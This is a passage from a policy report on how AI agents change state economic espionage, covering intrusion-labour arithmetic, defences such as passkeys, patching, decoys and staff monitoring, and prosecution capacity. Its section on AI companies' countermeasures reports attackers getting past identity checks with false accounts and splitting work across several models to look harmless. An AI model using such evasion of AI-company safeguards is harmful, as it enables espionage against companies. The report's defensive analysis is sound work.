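*Total labour with AI = s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + s₃/k₃ + s₄/k₄ + s₅/k₅ + s₆/k₆*

For a step that AI does not change, *k* is 1 and the labour stays the same. Computer engineers call this result Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine.

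The next table uses invented figures to compare two projects that differ only in how hard the product is to build. In both, AI makes the middle four steps ten times faster and doesn't change the speed of the first and last.

| Step | Simple product, staff-days without AI | Simple product, with AI | Difficult product, without AI | Difficult product, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to steal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
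| Researching targets | 15 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Gaining access | 25 | 2.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Finding and copying | 15 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Sorting and understanding | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Putting to use | 20 | 20 | 920 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 32.5 | 1,000 | 932.5 |

The simple project gets 3.1 times faster. Even if the middle four steps took no time, 25 staff-days would remain, so speeding them up can't make the project more than four times faster. The difficult project gets only 1.07 times faster.

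Thefts increase much more. The first four steps, which end with the state holding a copy, take 10.5 staff-days instead of 60, so the same labour produces 5.7 times as many thefts. The same pattern holds for any figures, as long as AI speeds up those four steps, taken together, by more than the last two, which are understanding and using the stolen material.

The formula treats all staff as interchangeable, but a hacker cannot take over the casting of turbine blades. If each step has its own team, the number of finished products depends on the team with the least capacity. Extra thefts could then lead to more products if a state's engineers are short of designs, but they add nothing if the engineers already have more than they can handle. The Soviet record contains evidence of both situations. Collectors left most of the weapons designers' requests unmet each year, yet military projects ignored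 most of the documents that did arrive.

The formula also leaves out mistakes. If staff spent ten extra days checking what the agents reported, the simple project would take 42.5 staff-days and the gain would fall from 3.1 to about 2.4.

### How much labour real intrusions took

Figures exist for the part of the project that happens on the network. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, asked ten Google hacking experts to estimate how much labour a Google specialist of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet.

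On average, attackers spent about 36 percent of their effort building the tools and 19 percent researching the target. They spent about 18 percent on what they did after gaining control, such as copying data, or 11 percent without the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, which was an outlier. The remaining 28 percent or so went on delivering the tools, breaking in and keeping control.

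These shares imply that if AI made tool-building ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole intrusion would take about two-thirds as much labour, a gain of 1.5 times. Speeding up research on the target as well would raise the gain to about 2 times. Hackers seem to be using AI where it saves them the most labour, since building tools was the most common use of AI among the accounts that Guru and colleagues examined.

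These shares are experts' estimates rather than records of hours worked. Only four of the 13 attacks are listed as state espionage, and the others include ransomware and the theft of customer records. A group that uses the same tools against many victims builds them only once, so faster tool-building saves it less work on each later victim. Nobody estimated the labour of reading the stolen material or building anything from it, so even the best data on attackers' effort don't cover the steps that determine whether a state gains.

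### Small suppliers

If agents do multiply thefts, many of the additional victims could be companies that previously weren't worth a tailored attack. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of skilled hackers has protected such companies, because attackers had to save tailored work for valuable targets and use generic automated attacks on everyone else. Agents can adapt to an unfamiliar system with little effort, so an attack can be worthwhile even if most attempts fail.

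An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the secret exceeds the cost. Suppose a supplier's designs are worth $20,000 to an attacker who has a one in ten chance of stealing them. The expected return is $2,000, so the attack is not worthwhile if it requires $10,000 of skilled labour, but it becomes worthwhile if the cost falls to $500.

Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the cases it disrupted. AI lowered attackers' costs and left the possible rewards largely unchanged, so targets that were once marginal became worth attacking. Small companies have also had some protection from running old or unusual systems that few hackers bothered to learn. Anthropic thinks this protection has gone, because agents can work out an obscure system quickly.

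*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) applies the argument to the Mittelstand, the mid-sized companies that make up much of German industry. Many of them have no round-the-clock security monitoring. Koch expects small criminals to buy packaged services that run the agents for them, rather than all becoming expert hackers themselves. He lists mid-sized manufacturers among the companies most exposed within 18 to 36 months. This is a forecast based on other people's reports.

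The argument is weaker for states than for criminals. Zhuo and colleagues assume an attacker who wants money and does not care whose it is. A state wants particular technologies, and most small companies do not have them. Each extra intrusion also adds to the risk of exposure and a diplomatic dispute, and AI does not reduce that risk.

But some suppliers hold what a state wants, such as the makers of drone components whose mailboxes the Russian-linked group copied. Hackers can also reach a supplier's customers through the supplier, as in the Cloud Hopper campaign. In one criminal case that Anthropic describes, hackers went through a single software provider to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. So states probably have more reason than before to attack small companies that supply strategic industries, but not small companies in general.

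There is little direct evidence that AI has increased attacks on smaller companies. Risk & Insurance's *Agentic AI Is Supercharging Commercial Espionage and Fraud* (2026) reports a survey by the insurer QBE of 400 decision-makers at American companies with 100 to 2,000 employees. Twenty-nine percent said their company had suffered at least one incident in the past year in which they believed the attacker had used AI. Victims can seldom tell whether an attacker used AI, and QBE benefits when companies worry about such attacks. The published summary gives no comparable figure for larger companies.

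### Would more thefts lead to more products?

More thefts could leave a state worse off if its analysts cannot keep up. In the invented example, if agents produced 5.7 times as many thefts but did not help read the stolen material, the state would need 5.7 times as many analysts. Otherwise unread material would pile up, and it might include the best documents.

This objection is weaker now because agents already sort what they steal, as they did for GTG-1002 and for the group that stole the drone software. The remaining problem is errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents screen 100,000 documents, of which 100 are valuable. If they find 90 of the valuable ones but also wrongly select 1 percent of the rest, engineers receive 1,089 documents, and only about one in twelve is valuable. That is far less to read than all 100,000, but the engineers who check the selection are probably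 the same people who would build the product.

More theft might still be worthwhile because a few items provide most of the value, as they did for East Germany. A state that steals ten times as much might find up to ten times as many of these, though probably fewer, since it presumably went after the most promising targets first.

Agents may also help with the engineering in the last step, which is a bigger threat to the conclusion. For hard products, a little help with engineering saves more time than a lot of help with theft. In the difficult project, making the last step 10 percent faster would save 84 staff-days, while making the four middle steps ten times faster would save 67.5. If agents also doubled the speed of the last step, the whole project would be 2.1 times faster instead of 1.07 times.

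Distillation shows that a stolen product can be quick to use when it is software. For physical products, thieves still need the skill that engineers gain through practice, and nobody has published a case or a test in which agents helped a thief build one. The conclusion that thefts grow faster than the products made from them is therefore well supported for intrusions aimed at engines or advanced chips, but weakly supported for those aimed at code. It could also fail for physical products if agents turn out to be good at the trial and error of manufacturing.

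### Who gains most

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has twice forecast which attackers would benefit most from AI. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, it compared highly capable states, mid-level groups and novices. The NCSC expected AI to help novices more than top states in researching targets and writing deceptive messages. It expected AI to help all three groups equally in copying data out, and not to help novices move through a victim's network.

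In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Novices would gain "from a low base". The two forecasts are compatible because a novice can improve by a larger multiple while a state adds more victims. For example, a novice that went from one victim to ten would improve tenfold and add nine victims, while a state that went from 100 to 300 would improve threefold and add 200.

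*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also found the largest increase in risk in a phishing scenario with a low-skilled attacker. Its estimates suggested that AI tools were more likely to hinder or mislead the most capable attackers than to help them. But the reasoning behind those estimates came from AI models standing in for human experts. The paper also dates from December 2025, before any model had completed AISI's simulated attacks.

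Anthropic makes a stronger claim than either, saying that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its best example is the French-speaking activist who, working alone with stolen access keys, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. The Russian-linked group targeted more than 20. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk score, which fits Anthropic's claim.

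These cases show that one person can now run a campaign that used to need a team, but not that one person can do what a state can. The activist mostly attacked political parties, media outlets and their software providers, while the Russian-linked group attacked ministries and defence bodies and kept rebuilding its malware to stay hidden. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so the individuals in its report are presumably among the most successful. It says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. States may still have an advantage over individuals in attacking well-defended companies, because they are more patient and better at staying hidden.

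Automation has moved faster than the NCSC expected, however. In 2025 it judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed. Google has since described an attack that involved no people, though it was too conspicuous for espionage. In December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using agents against government and infrastructure (Constantin, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, 2026). If skilled hackers become less necessary, states that employ many of them will lose some of their advantage.

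In economic espionage, though, the thief also needs engineers to make use of what was stolen. The activist published stolen records and the criminals demanded ransoms, so neither had to build anything. An individual who stole an engine design could only try to sell it. AI may be closing the gap in hacking skill, but it has not given anyone the industrial capacity to build aircraft.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in July 2026 that states with little hacking talent might carry out sophisticated intrusions by combining a few operators with powerful agents. Among those states, the ones with good engineers would probably gain most, because they are short of the labour that agents supply. The last step might take them 20 staff-days, while a state without the industry would need 920. A state that already has many hackers and engineers would mainly gain the ability to attack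 more companies at once. The public state-linked cases involve China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which all had capable hackers before they had agents, so these cases can't be used to test this prediction.

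## Technical and workplace defences

If agents let a state attack ten times as many companies, a defence that needs a person to deal with each attempt will need ten times as many people. A defence scales if the work it requires does not grow with the number of attempts. A lock scales in this way, but a guard who questions every visitor does not.

A cheap defence may still let through a fixed share of attempts. A filter that stops 99 percent of deceptive emails lets in one if an attacker sends a hundred and ten if the attacker sends a thousand. The defences that hold up best block a route completely, or so nearly that an attacker would need far more attempts to get the same result.

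### Sign-in that cannot be phished

Phishing-resistant sign-in, which most consumers know as the passkey, prevents employees from giving away a password on a fake website. The employee's phone, computer or security key holds a secret that never leaves the device and works only with the genuine site, so a fake page collects nothing an attacker can reuse.

The US Department of Agriculture gave FIDO authentication to about 40,000 staff, according to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. They included laboratory workers whose smartcards might not have survived decontamination. CISA explains in *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication* that attackers cannot get into an account even if the employee believes the phishing message and does what it asks. This protection matters a great deal if AI can write tailored emails that half of the recipients click on, although a click can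 do harm in other ways.

The best measurement covers multifactor sign-in, a broader category that requires something besides a password. Meyer, Burt and Romero (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity. Multifactor sign-in reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22 percent, and by 98.56 percent where the password had already leaked. If the 99.22 percent reduction applied to every attempt, an attacker would need about 128 times as many attempts to break into the same number of accounts. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes the sign-in system they studied. Their figures include weaker methods, such as codes sent by text message, so phishing-resistant sign-in probably does better.

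Microsoft also has a commercial interest in phishing-resistant sign-in, but it has adopted the method itself. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), it now protects 99.97 percent of user-device combinations at the company. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* (2026) lists it, along with tight control of powerful accounts, among "the best safeguards against cyber attacks". Other organisations are far behind. Underhill's *New Report Finds 43% of Security Pros Still Use Passwords* (2026) describes a survey in which 43 percent of security professionals still used passwords at work.

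Secure sign-in does not keep out every intruder. Townsend (2026) reports in *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* that an attacker who gets in once may be able to add their own sign-in key, so someone has to check which keys each account accepts. A disloyal employee or a North Korean worker with a false identity receives a valid key from the company. Many other intruders first get in without signing in, by exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software.

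### Fast patching and the price of haste

In 2025, software flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year running, accounting for 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, according to Kutscher. Stolen login details accounted for 9 percent and email phishing for 6 percent, down from 22 percent in 2022, SecurityWeek reports. A company that installs the software maker's patch for a flaw stops all attackers who rely on that flaw, however many there are.

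Companies have to install patches quickly because each patch points attackers to the flaw it fixes. Microsoft's attack-testing team says that "a patch is also a disclosure". In a November summary of its annual findings, Microsoft (2026) put the median time from a flaw's discovery in the wild to a working attack at under 24 hours. Google's fully automated case that month relied on victims who had not yet installed a patch.

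Mandiant calculated that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch existed, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. A minority of flaws that attackers used in secret for months could produce that average, so quick patching is still worthwhile for the rest. But a state that finds its own flaw can use it until somebody else finds it too.

The work of patching grows with the number of flaws, not the number of attempted attacks, and AI is finding far more flaws. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a security firm's count reported in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which sells automated security testing, says companies install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing.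 These patches change components that everything else depends on, so a faulty one can stop a whole system.

Several outages that month showed what such failures can look like. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes disruption to Microsoft's email on 11 November, a network fault that grounded American flights for more than four hours on 13 November, and payment delays at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November the National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified information. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that hackers had caused them.

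Officials have linked only the NSA outage to the race to patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" after staff repaired the PHP flaws that AI had helped to find. The agency spoke of scheduled maintenance, which could be the same event. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. Some experts suspect that patching contributed to the other outages, which is possible, but they have not shown that it did.

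Companies can reduce the risk by first patching the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, there are 1,363 of these, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, quoted in The Straits Times. A company that started with them would have about a seventieth as many flaws to patch at first. The list is a poor guide to espionage, though, because it will not include a flaw that a spy has used quietly for a year. For systems that face the internet, a company might try a patch on a few machines for an hour or two and then install it everywhere, because a trial of several weeks would leave attackers too much time.

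### Separate storage and limits on copying

A company can keep its most valuable designs on a network that its office computers cannot easily reach, and admit only the engineers who need them. An intruder who gets into an ordinary employee's email would still need to get into that network to reach the designs. Microsoft says it has removed public access to more than 732,000 of its resources and is extending network isolation across a million. Those figures don't show how many intruders these measures stopped.

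In the best test of network separation, on AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra got past it in every attempt. Nobody was responding to alarms there, so separation might do better in a well-run company. It mainly delays an intruder, which is useful if somebody is watching. Cutting the connection entirely is a stronger defence, but Stuxnet still damaged centrifuges at a plant whose control systems reportedly had no internet connection.

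Engineers also need access to the designs to do their work. Linwei Ding was authorised to read the Google documents he took, so separating networks would not have stopped him. A company cannot lock away its email either, and that email may contain the fault reports and records of failed tests that make a design usable.

Limits on bulk copying work better against some thieves than others. APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one victim in ten months, about 21 gigabytes a day, and Chenguang Gong copied more than 3,600 files in about four weeks. A daily limit would have slowed both. Ding took 1,255 documents over nearly a year, which is about five per working day if he spread them evenly, and an engineer might well open that many for his job. A rule against sending any confidential file to a personal account would have been more useful in his case, because it would apply however few files he sent.

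Agents may make volume limits less effective. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that agents could read material inside the victim's network and send out only what matters. A thief who needs 50 documents instead of a whole archive can stay under almost any limit that still lets engineers do their jobs.

### Logs and decoys

A company that cannot keep every intruder out needs to find those who get in. Keeping network logs for longer is a cheap first step, since the cost depends on how busy the network is, not on how many people attack it. Logs are usually kept for 90 days, which is too short for catching spies. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. Logs alone do not prevent theft, and staff need time to read them, but without them a victim may never learn what it lost.

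Signature detection, which compares software on the network with a list of known malicious programs, scales badly. Intruders used to have to build a new tool themselves each time defenders recognised one. The Russian-linked group's agents did this automatically. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Watching for unusual behaviour works better, because a thief with new software still has to search for files and copy them. Microsoft added more than 100 detections of this kind in a year.

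Decoys shift the burden back to the intruder. A decoy is a fake server, password or document that looks valuable and that nobody has an honest reason to touch, so an alarm from one is nearly always genuine. The idea dates back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

Decoys work better the more an intruder looks around. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 folders on a network are fake and the intruder opens folders at random. Opening 100 folders gives about a 65 percent chance of hitting at least one decoy, and opening 300 gives about a 97 percent chance. An agent's great advantage is that it can read everything, but doing so makes it easier to detect. An intruder who already knows which folder to open would be much safer.

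In the largest study of decoys, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers who explored a network with decoys interacted with them extensively, even when the researchers had warned them. That is good evidence about people, but the main evidence about agents comes from Palisade Research, which ran a decoy server designed to tell AI agents from other visitors. Palisade checked how fast each visitor replied and whether it followed instructions that only a language model would be likely to obey. By early 2026 the server had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen looked like agents, and both tests confirmed three of them.

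Palisade's researchers concluded from the low count that autonomous hacking agents existed but were not yet a significant force. That was reasonable at the time, but agents have since attacked hundreds of organisations. The server was also a low-value target that mostly drew automated scans, so it was a poor place to look for spies. The method could work better on a company's internal network, with a fake folder of turbine drawings as bait.

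Decoys catch only intruders who touch them, and skilled intruders can sometimes recognise them. A badly isolated decoy can give an attacker a foothold. The company's own backup programs and AI assistants may also open every folder they can reach, so staff must keep them away from the decoys to keep false alarms rare. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that a decoy system costs from a few thousand dollars to millions.

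### Watching staff

Defences against outsiders do little to stop someone who already works for the company, so some employers use software that scores staff for suspicious behaviour. Because thieves are rare, even a good system can flag far more innocent people than thieves. If 5 of a company's 50,000 staff are stealing secrets, a system that catches 80 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 4 thieves and about 500 innocent people.

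| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest staff | about 500 | about 49,495 | 49,995 |

The system raises about 504 alarms, and 4 of them are genuine:

*Share of alarms that are genuine = 4 ÷ (4 + 500) ≈ 0.8 percent*

So only one flagged employee in 126 is a thief. Catching all five thieves would improve that only to one in 101. Cutting the share of innocent employees who are flagged to 0.1 percent would help far more, because it would leave about 50 false alarms and make roughly one alarm in 14 genuine.

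The cost of monitoring staff depends mostly on how many there are. If recruiters using AI turned 50 employees into thieves instead of 5, the system would raise 540 alarms instead of 504, so ten times as many thieves would add little work. At four hours per alarm, the 504 cases would occupy one investigator for about a year, which isn't very expensive.

The larger harm is to about 500 honest people, who come under suspicion because of a computer's score. An investigator who knows that almost every case is innocent may also clear the guilty ones quickly, as Google's investigator cleared Ding after one interview. Heavy monitoring could also make staff less willing to help the company. GE's engineer helped the FBI catch Xu Yanjun, but employees who expect to be treated as suspects have less reason to report a strange approach.

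Employers should monitor access to sensitive files under the same rules for everyone who can open them. If a company watched only staff from a particular country, nearly all of those watched would be innocent. Even if 2,000 of the 50,000 employees were born there and, improbably, all five thieves were among them, the other 1,995 would have stolen nothing. The company would also miss a thief like Peter Williams, an Australian who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Treating employees worse because of their national origin is generally unlawful in the United States, and it could drive away the engineers that a foreign talent programme hopes to recruit.

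Other workplace measures are less intrusive. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to label their secrets, restrict who can see them, and train staff and contractors to report offers of paid "consulting". It quotes an FBI official who says foreign agents may first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper, and only later for company information. The cost of training doesn't rise with the number of approaches, but somebody has to read each report. Steptoe gives no evidence of how much theft such training prevents.

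Checking identities in person is more promising against North Korea's false employees. AI lets one operator send thousands of job applications, but a company has to check only the people it decides to hire. KnowBe4 interviewed its false employee four times by video without exposing him. It would have been harder for him to collect his laptop in person at an office under a stolen identity. Accomplices in the company's country could still appear in a worker's place, and in-person checks are inconvenient for companies that hire people who live far away. The evidence for these checks comes from a handful of cases.

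### Countermeasures at AI companies

An AI company can interrupt attacks on 30 organisations by cutting off one customer, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, even if none of the 30 does anything. But this works only against people who use the company's models, and a spy can run an open-weight model privately.

Blocking requests as they arrive works best at high volume. Guru and colleagues report that software on Anthropic's most capable models automatically blocks prohibited work such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so Anthropic handles riskier requests that could help either group through a verification programme for security professionals. A strict filter obstructs honest researchers, but a lenient one helps anyone with a good cover story. The best sign that blocking works is that Anthropic found no hacking on its strongest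 models, though this is weak evidence.

Banning accounts is slower because people usually have to investigate first. Anthropic spent ten days investigating GTG-1002. Identity checks are supposed to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts, but the networks that supplied Chinese companies with access to Claude got past such checks with false identities and thousands of accounts. The checks also do not stop attackers who use a real customer's account. In one criminal case Anthropic describes, attackers stole a company's access key and used it against other organisations for about three weeks.

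Warning victims and sharing findings can let one discovery help many companies. Anthropic says it shared what it learned with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Hackers can make each part of their work look harmless by dividing it among several companies' models, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would combine their observations. They also want a common format for alerts, so that recipients can act on them faster.

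The exchange would be useful, but it would give competitors and governments information about private customers. If one company wrongly reported a customer, several others might cut that customer off at once.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose that agents carry verifiable identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure. Spies would not identify their agents this way, but if all legitimate agents carried identifiers, a power company could be more suspicious of agents without them.

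### Defenders' own agents

Defenders can use agents for the same work as attackers, and they have an advantage. Models find flaws more reliably when they can read the source code, and a company has the code for its own software. Microsoft built a group of agents that examines a cloud service's code, network and account settings together, and its engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of the agents' findings. A high rate matters because engineers waste time on every false finding.

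Defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is better at exploiting bugs than at repairing them. But Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, called AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. They could both be right, since finding a flaw first doesn't protect a defender until the repair is installed on every machine. Automated installation helps, and Microsoft says it patches about 3 million flaws a month this way in containers, the packages in which companies run much of their software.

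Security teams can also use AI to sort alarms. In some teams up to 99 percent of alarms are false, according to a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite. In a controlled test, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45 to 61 percent faster than those without it, and were more accurate. In a simulated exercise, an agent trained on two years of incidents cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alarms people had to review.

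These results are encouraging, but they come from artificial settings, and independent evaluations in working companies are scarce. Halving the alarms people review would offset only a doubling of attacks. If attacks rose tenfold, the agent would have to dismiss far more alarms on its own, and if it dismissed a real intrusion, the company would be falsely reassured. An intruder might also try to mislead the agent. In the exercise, analysts approved every critical action at first and let the agent handle routine decisions only once it had proved reliable. Microsoft's testers found that staff sometimes ignore such approval requests, so human approval is an incomplete safeguard.

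A mathematical proof offers stronger protection than any search for flaws, because a search can miss one. A proof might establish, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Verifying software this way has been prohibitively slow. Specialists took 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system core. Agents that write proofs for a computer to check could make the work much faster.

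Few measures pass the scaling test as completely as a proof, but a proof covers only the property it states, not longer inputs, other software on the same machine or an employee who emails the designs to a friend. A developer who changes the code has to prove it again, and most of the software companies run has no such proof. Nobody has yet shown that such a proof prevented a theft.

### Ranking the measures

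The table lists measures from most to least useful. Those whose cost does not rise with the number of attempts generally come first, and among them, those with stronger evidence rank higher.

| Measure | Cost as attempts multiply | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Flat | Strong: a large study of multifactor sign-in and use by whole organisations | Software flaws and insiders |
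| Fast patching | Flat, but rises as AI finds more flaws | Good: attackers often use flaws that already have a repair | Outages, and flaws nobody has repaired yet |
| Decoys | Flat | Good for human intruders, thin for agents | They catch only those who touch them |
| Logs kept for over a year | Flat to keep, rising to read | Fair: investigators often lacked the logs they needed | They help after the theft |
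| Separate storage | Flat | Mixed: agents crossed it in AISI's undefended range | People who are allowed in |
| In-person identity checks | Rises with hiring | A few cases | Accomplices |
| Limits on copying | Flat | Argument from cases | Patient or selective thieves |
| Machine-checked proofs | Flat | Certain for the stated property, with no evidence yet on theft | Narrow coverage |
| AI companies' safeguards | Rises slowly | Mostly the companies' own accounts | Privately run models |
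| AI sorting of alarms | Rises slowly | Controlled tests | Wrongly dismissed alarms |
| Scoring staff behaviour | Nearly flat | Weak | Hundreds of false accusations |
| Detection by known signatures | Rises with each new tool | Agents have already got around it | Rebuilt malware |

Some of these rankings are close calls. Proofs rank low because they cover little software, so they could rise quickly if AI makes them routine. Separate storage would rank higher if AISI repeated its test with defenders present and the agents failed. Scoring staff ranks low, despite its nearly flat cost, because it harms innocent people.

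### What a small supplier can afford

A supplier with 50 employees cannot staff a security team around the clock. In an EU survey that Koch cites, 90 percent of small and mid-sized firms said a cybersecurity problem would seriously affect their business within a week, and 57 percent said it could probably put them out of business. These firms were presumably thinking of disruption. A firm notices at once when its computers stop working but may never notice that someone copied its drawings, so it has less reason to pay for protection against theft.

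The measures near the top of the ranking are among the cheapest. Koch's roadmap for the first 30 days begins with phishing-resistant sign-in for administrators and anyone who connects remotely, and a review of how the help desk resets accounts. Microsoft offers its business customers secure default settings at no extra cost. A small firm can also let its software update automatically. Fast patching is less risky for small firms, because a faulty update that could ground an airline might only interrupt their work for a morning. A few fake passwords and documents would probably cost much less than a decoy server.

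Scoring staff makes no sense for a firm this small. At the rates in the example above, a firm with 50 employees would expect 0.005 thieves and one false alarm for every two checks. The owner does better by deciding who can open the customer's drawings. Proofs cost the supplier nothing if the developers of the free software it uses adopt them.

Most small firms will have to buy monitoring from a provider. That gives them skilled staff they could never hire, but also a weakness they share with the provider's other clients. The Cloud Hopper intruders reached their victims through such providers, so a small supplier should limit what its provider's staff can open. Its large customer has more money and often more to lose, so it could pay for the supplier's protection. The customer could also send only the drawings the supplier needs to make its part.

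## Prosecution, sanctions and agreements between states

A company can block a foreign thief, but only a government can punish one or bargain with the state behind the theft. Prosecution is hard to scale because every case needs its own investigators, lawyers and court time. Sanctions could scale better, since one order can hit a company that profits from many thefts, and an agreement between two leaders could in principle cover every theft. It is much harder to find out whether any of these measures has made states steal less.

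### How many cases the FBI can carry

In early 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau had about 1,000 investigations into attempted Chinese theft of American technology, in all 56 of its field offices. According to DefenceTalk, the FBI's head of counter-intelligence added that cases involving the Chinese government had led to 24 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year. That is roughly one arrest a year for every 40 investigations.

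By January 2022 Wray's figure was over 2,000, with a new case about every 12 hours. That is about double his earlier figure, probably because the two count different things. ExecutiveGov reported that in July 2020 Wray had already said that almost half of the FBI's nearly 5,000 counter-intelligence investigations concerned China, and that agents opened a new one every 10 hours. KION's *FBI opens a new investigation into China 'every 10 hours'* reports that he gave senators similar numbers. Counter-intelligence covers spying on the government as well as on companies. On that broader count the caseload was flat, and ClearanceJobs (2022) described the slower pace of new cases as a mild improvement.

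The 2022 figures also allow a rough estimate of how long a case takes. The FBI opened one every 12 hours, or about 730 a year, so if the caseload was steady at 2,000, the average investigation stayed open for about 2.7 years (2,000 ÷ 730). If the FBI had to open twice as many cases with the same staff, it would have to finish each in half the time or let them pile up. Wray told Congress that China's hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if those staff worked only on China, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

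The newest public figure is the FBI's statement that its counter-intelligence arrests, as opposed to cases, rose by 35 percent between January and December 2025. The bureau gave that figure during a dispute over whether it still has enough counter-intelligence agents. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* reports figures that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, obtained from the bureau. They show that its director, Kash Patel, had assigned nearly a quarter of all agents to immigration enforcement, and nearly 40 percent in the largest field offices. Former agents said that specialists in China, Russia and Iran were taking turns on immigration cases. Robert Anderson, who led FBI counter-intelligence from 2012 to 2014, called it "a disaster".

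The FBI replied that it was working with other agencies, publicising its adversaries' tactics and preparing for the effects of AI. But many of the cases that led to its arrests began before Patel took over. Michael Rochford, a former head of its counter-espionage section, objected that "arrests are never the measure of success". Agents sometimes learn more from a spy they leave in place or persuade to change sides than from one they arrest.

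The Justice Department section that handles espionage cases shrank from 40 lawyers to 27 within weeks, according to NOTUS. Raw Story's *'Living legend' chased off in DOJ purge* relays a later NOTUS report of a significant backlog. Hannah Rabinowitz of CNN reported that Patel fired a dozen people from a unit that monitored Iranian threats, days before the United States went to war with Iran. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that skilled leaders remained in many key posts but had much less expertise behind them.

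Most of these critics are former or anonymous officials, and none has said how many trade secret cases stalled. Some prosecutors still want to pursue these cases. Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor for the San Francisco Bay Area, names economic espionage among his top priorities in Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026). But prosecutors can't take on many more cases with fewer specialists.

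The FBI faced a similar shortage in 2002, when David Szady, its new head of counter-intelligence, decided that its agents could not follow every possible spy. He asked them to work out what spies in their area would want and to warn the people who had it. In Wisconsin, FBI agents helped a maker of carbon-fibre tubing set up alerts for suspicious orders. The work required depends on the number of things worth stealing rather than the number of attempts, so this approach should hold up better than prosecution if AI agents multiply the attempts.

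The government needs to know which companies matter, but Feith says in his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that Washington has no systematic way to notice when a start-up becomes strategically important. Officials often find out because the company has won a defence contract or suffered an intrusion. He suggests giving such companies a named contact, better warnings and voluntary security checks.

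### Why a state's role is hard to prove

To win an economic espionage conviction, a prosecutor has to show that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign state, and the charges against Linwei Ding failed on this point. The best evidence may also be secret. Defence lawyers can demand that prosecutors disclose intelligence in open court, a tactic called graymail, and the government sometimes drops charges instead. Former FBI officials partly blame graymail for the weak outcomes against Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist who pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information in 2000, and Katrina Leung, an FBI informant who admitted only tax offences. Both denied spying for China. Those cases concerned government secrets, but prosecutors face the same difficulty when their proof that someone stole from a company for a foreign government comes from an intercepted call.

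Some witnesses have also fled to China, according to David Shedd in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), the transcript of a June hearing. He wants a way to conclude such prosecutions without them but does not explain what it would be. It would be hard to design one, because defendants in American courts have the right to confront the witnesses against them.

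AI weakens another kind of evidence. Investigators have often reasoned that only a state could have carried out a particularly skilful intrusion. Some invented figures show how much this inference depends on skill being scarce. Suppose that states are behind one intrusion in five, and that half of state groups but only 1 percent of criminal groups could manage a certain break-in. Then the chance that a state did it is:

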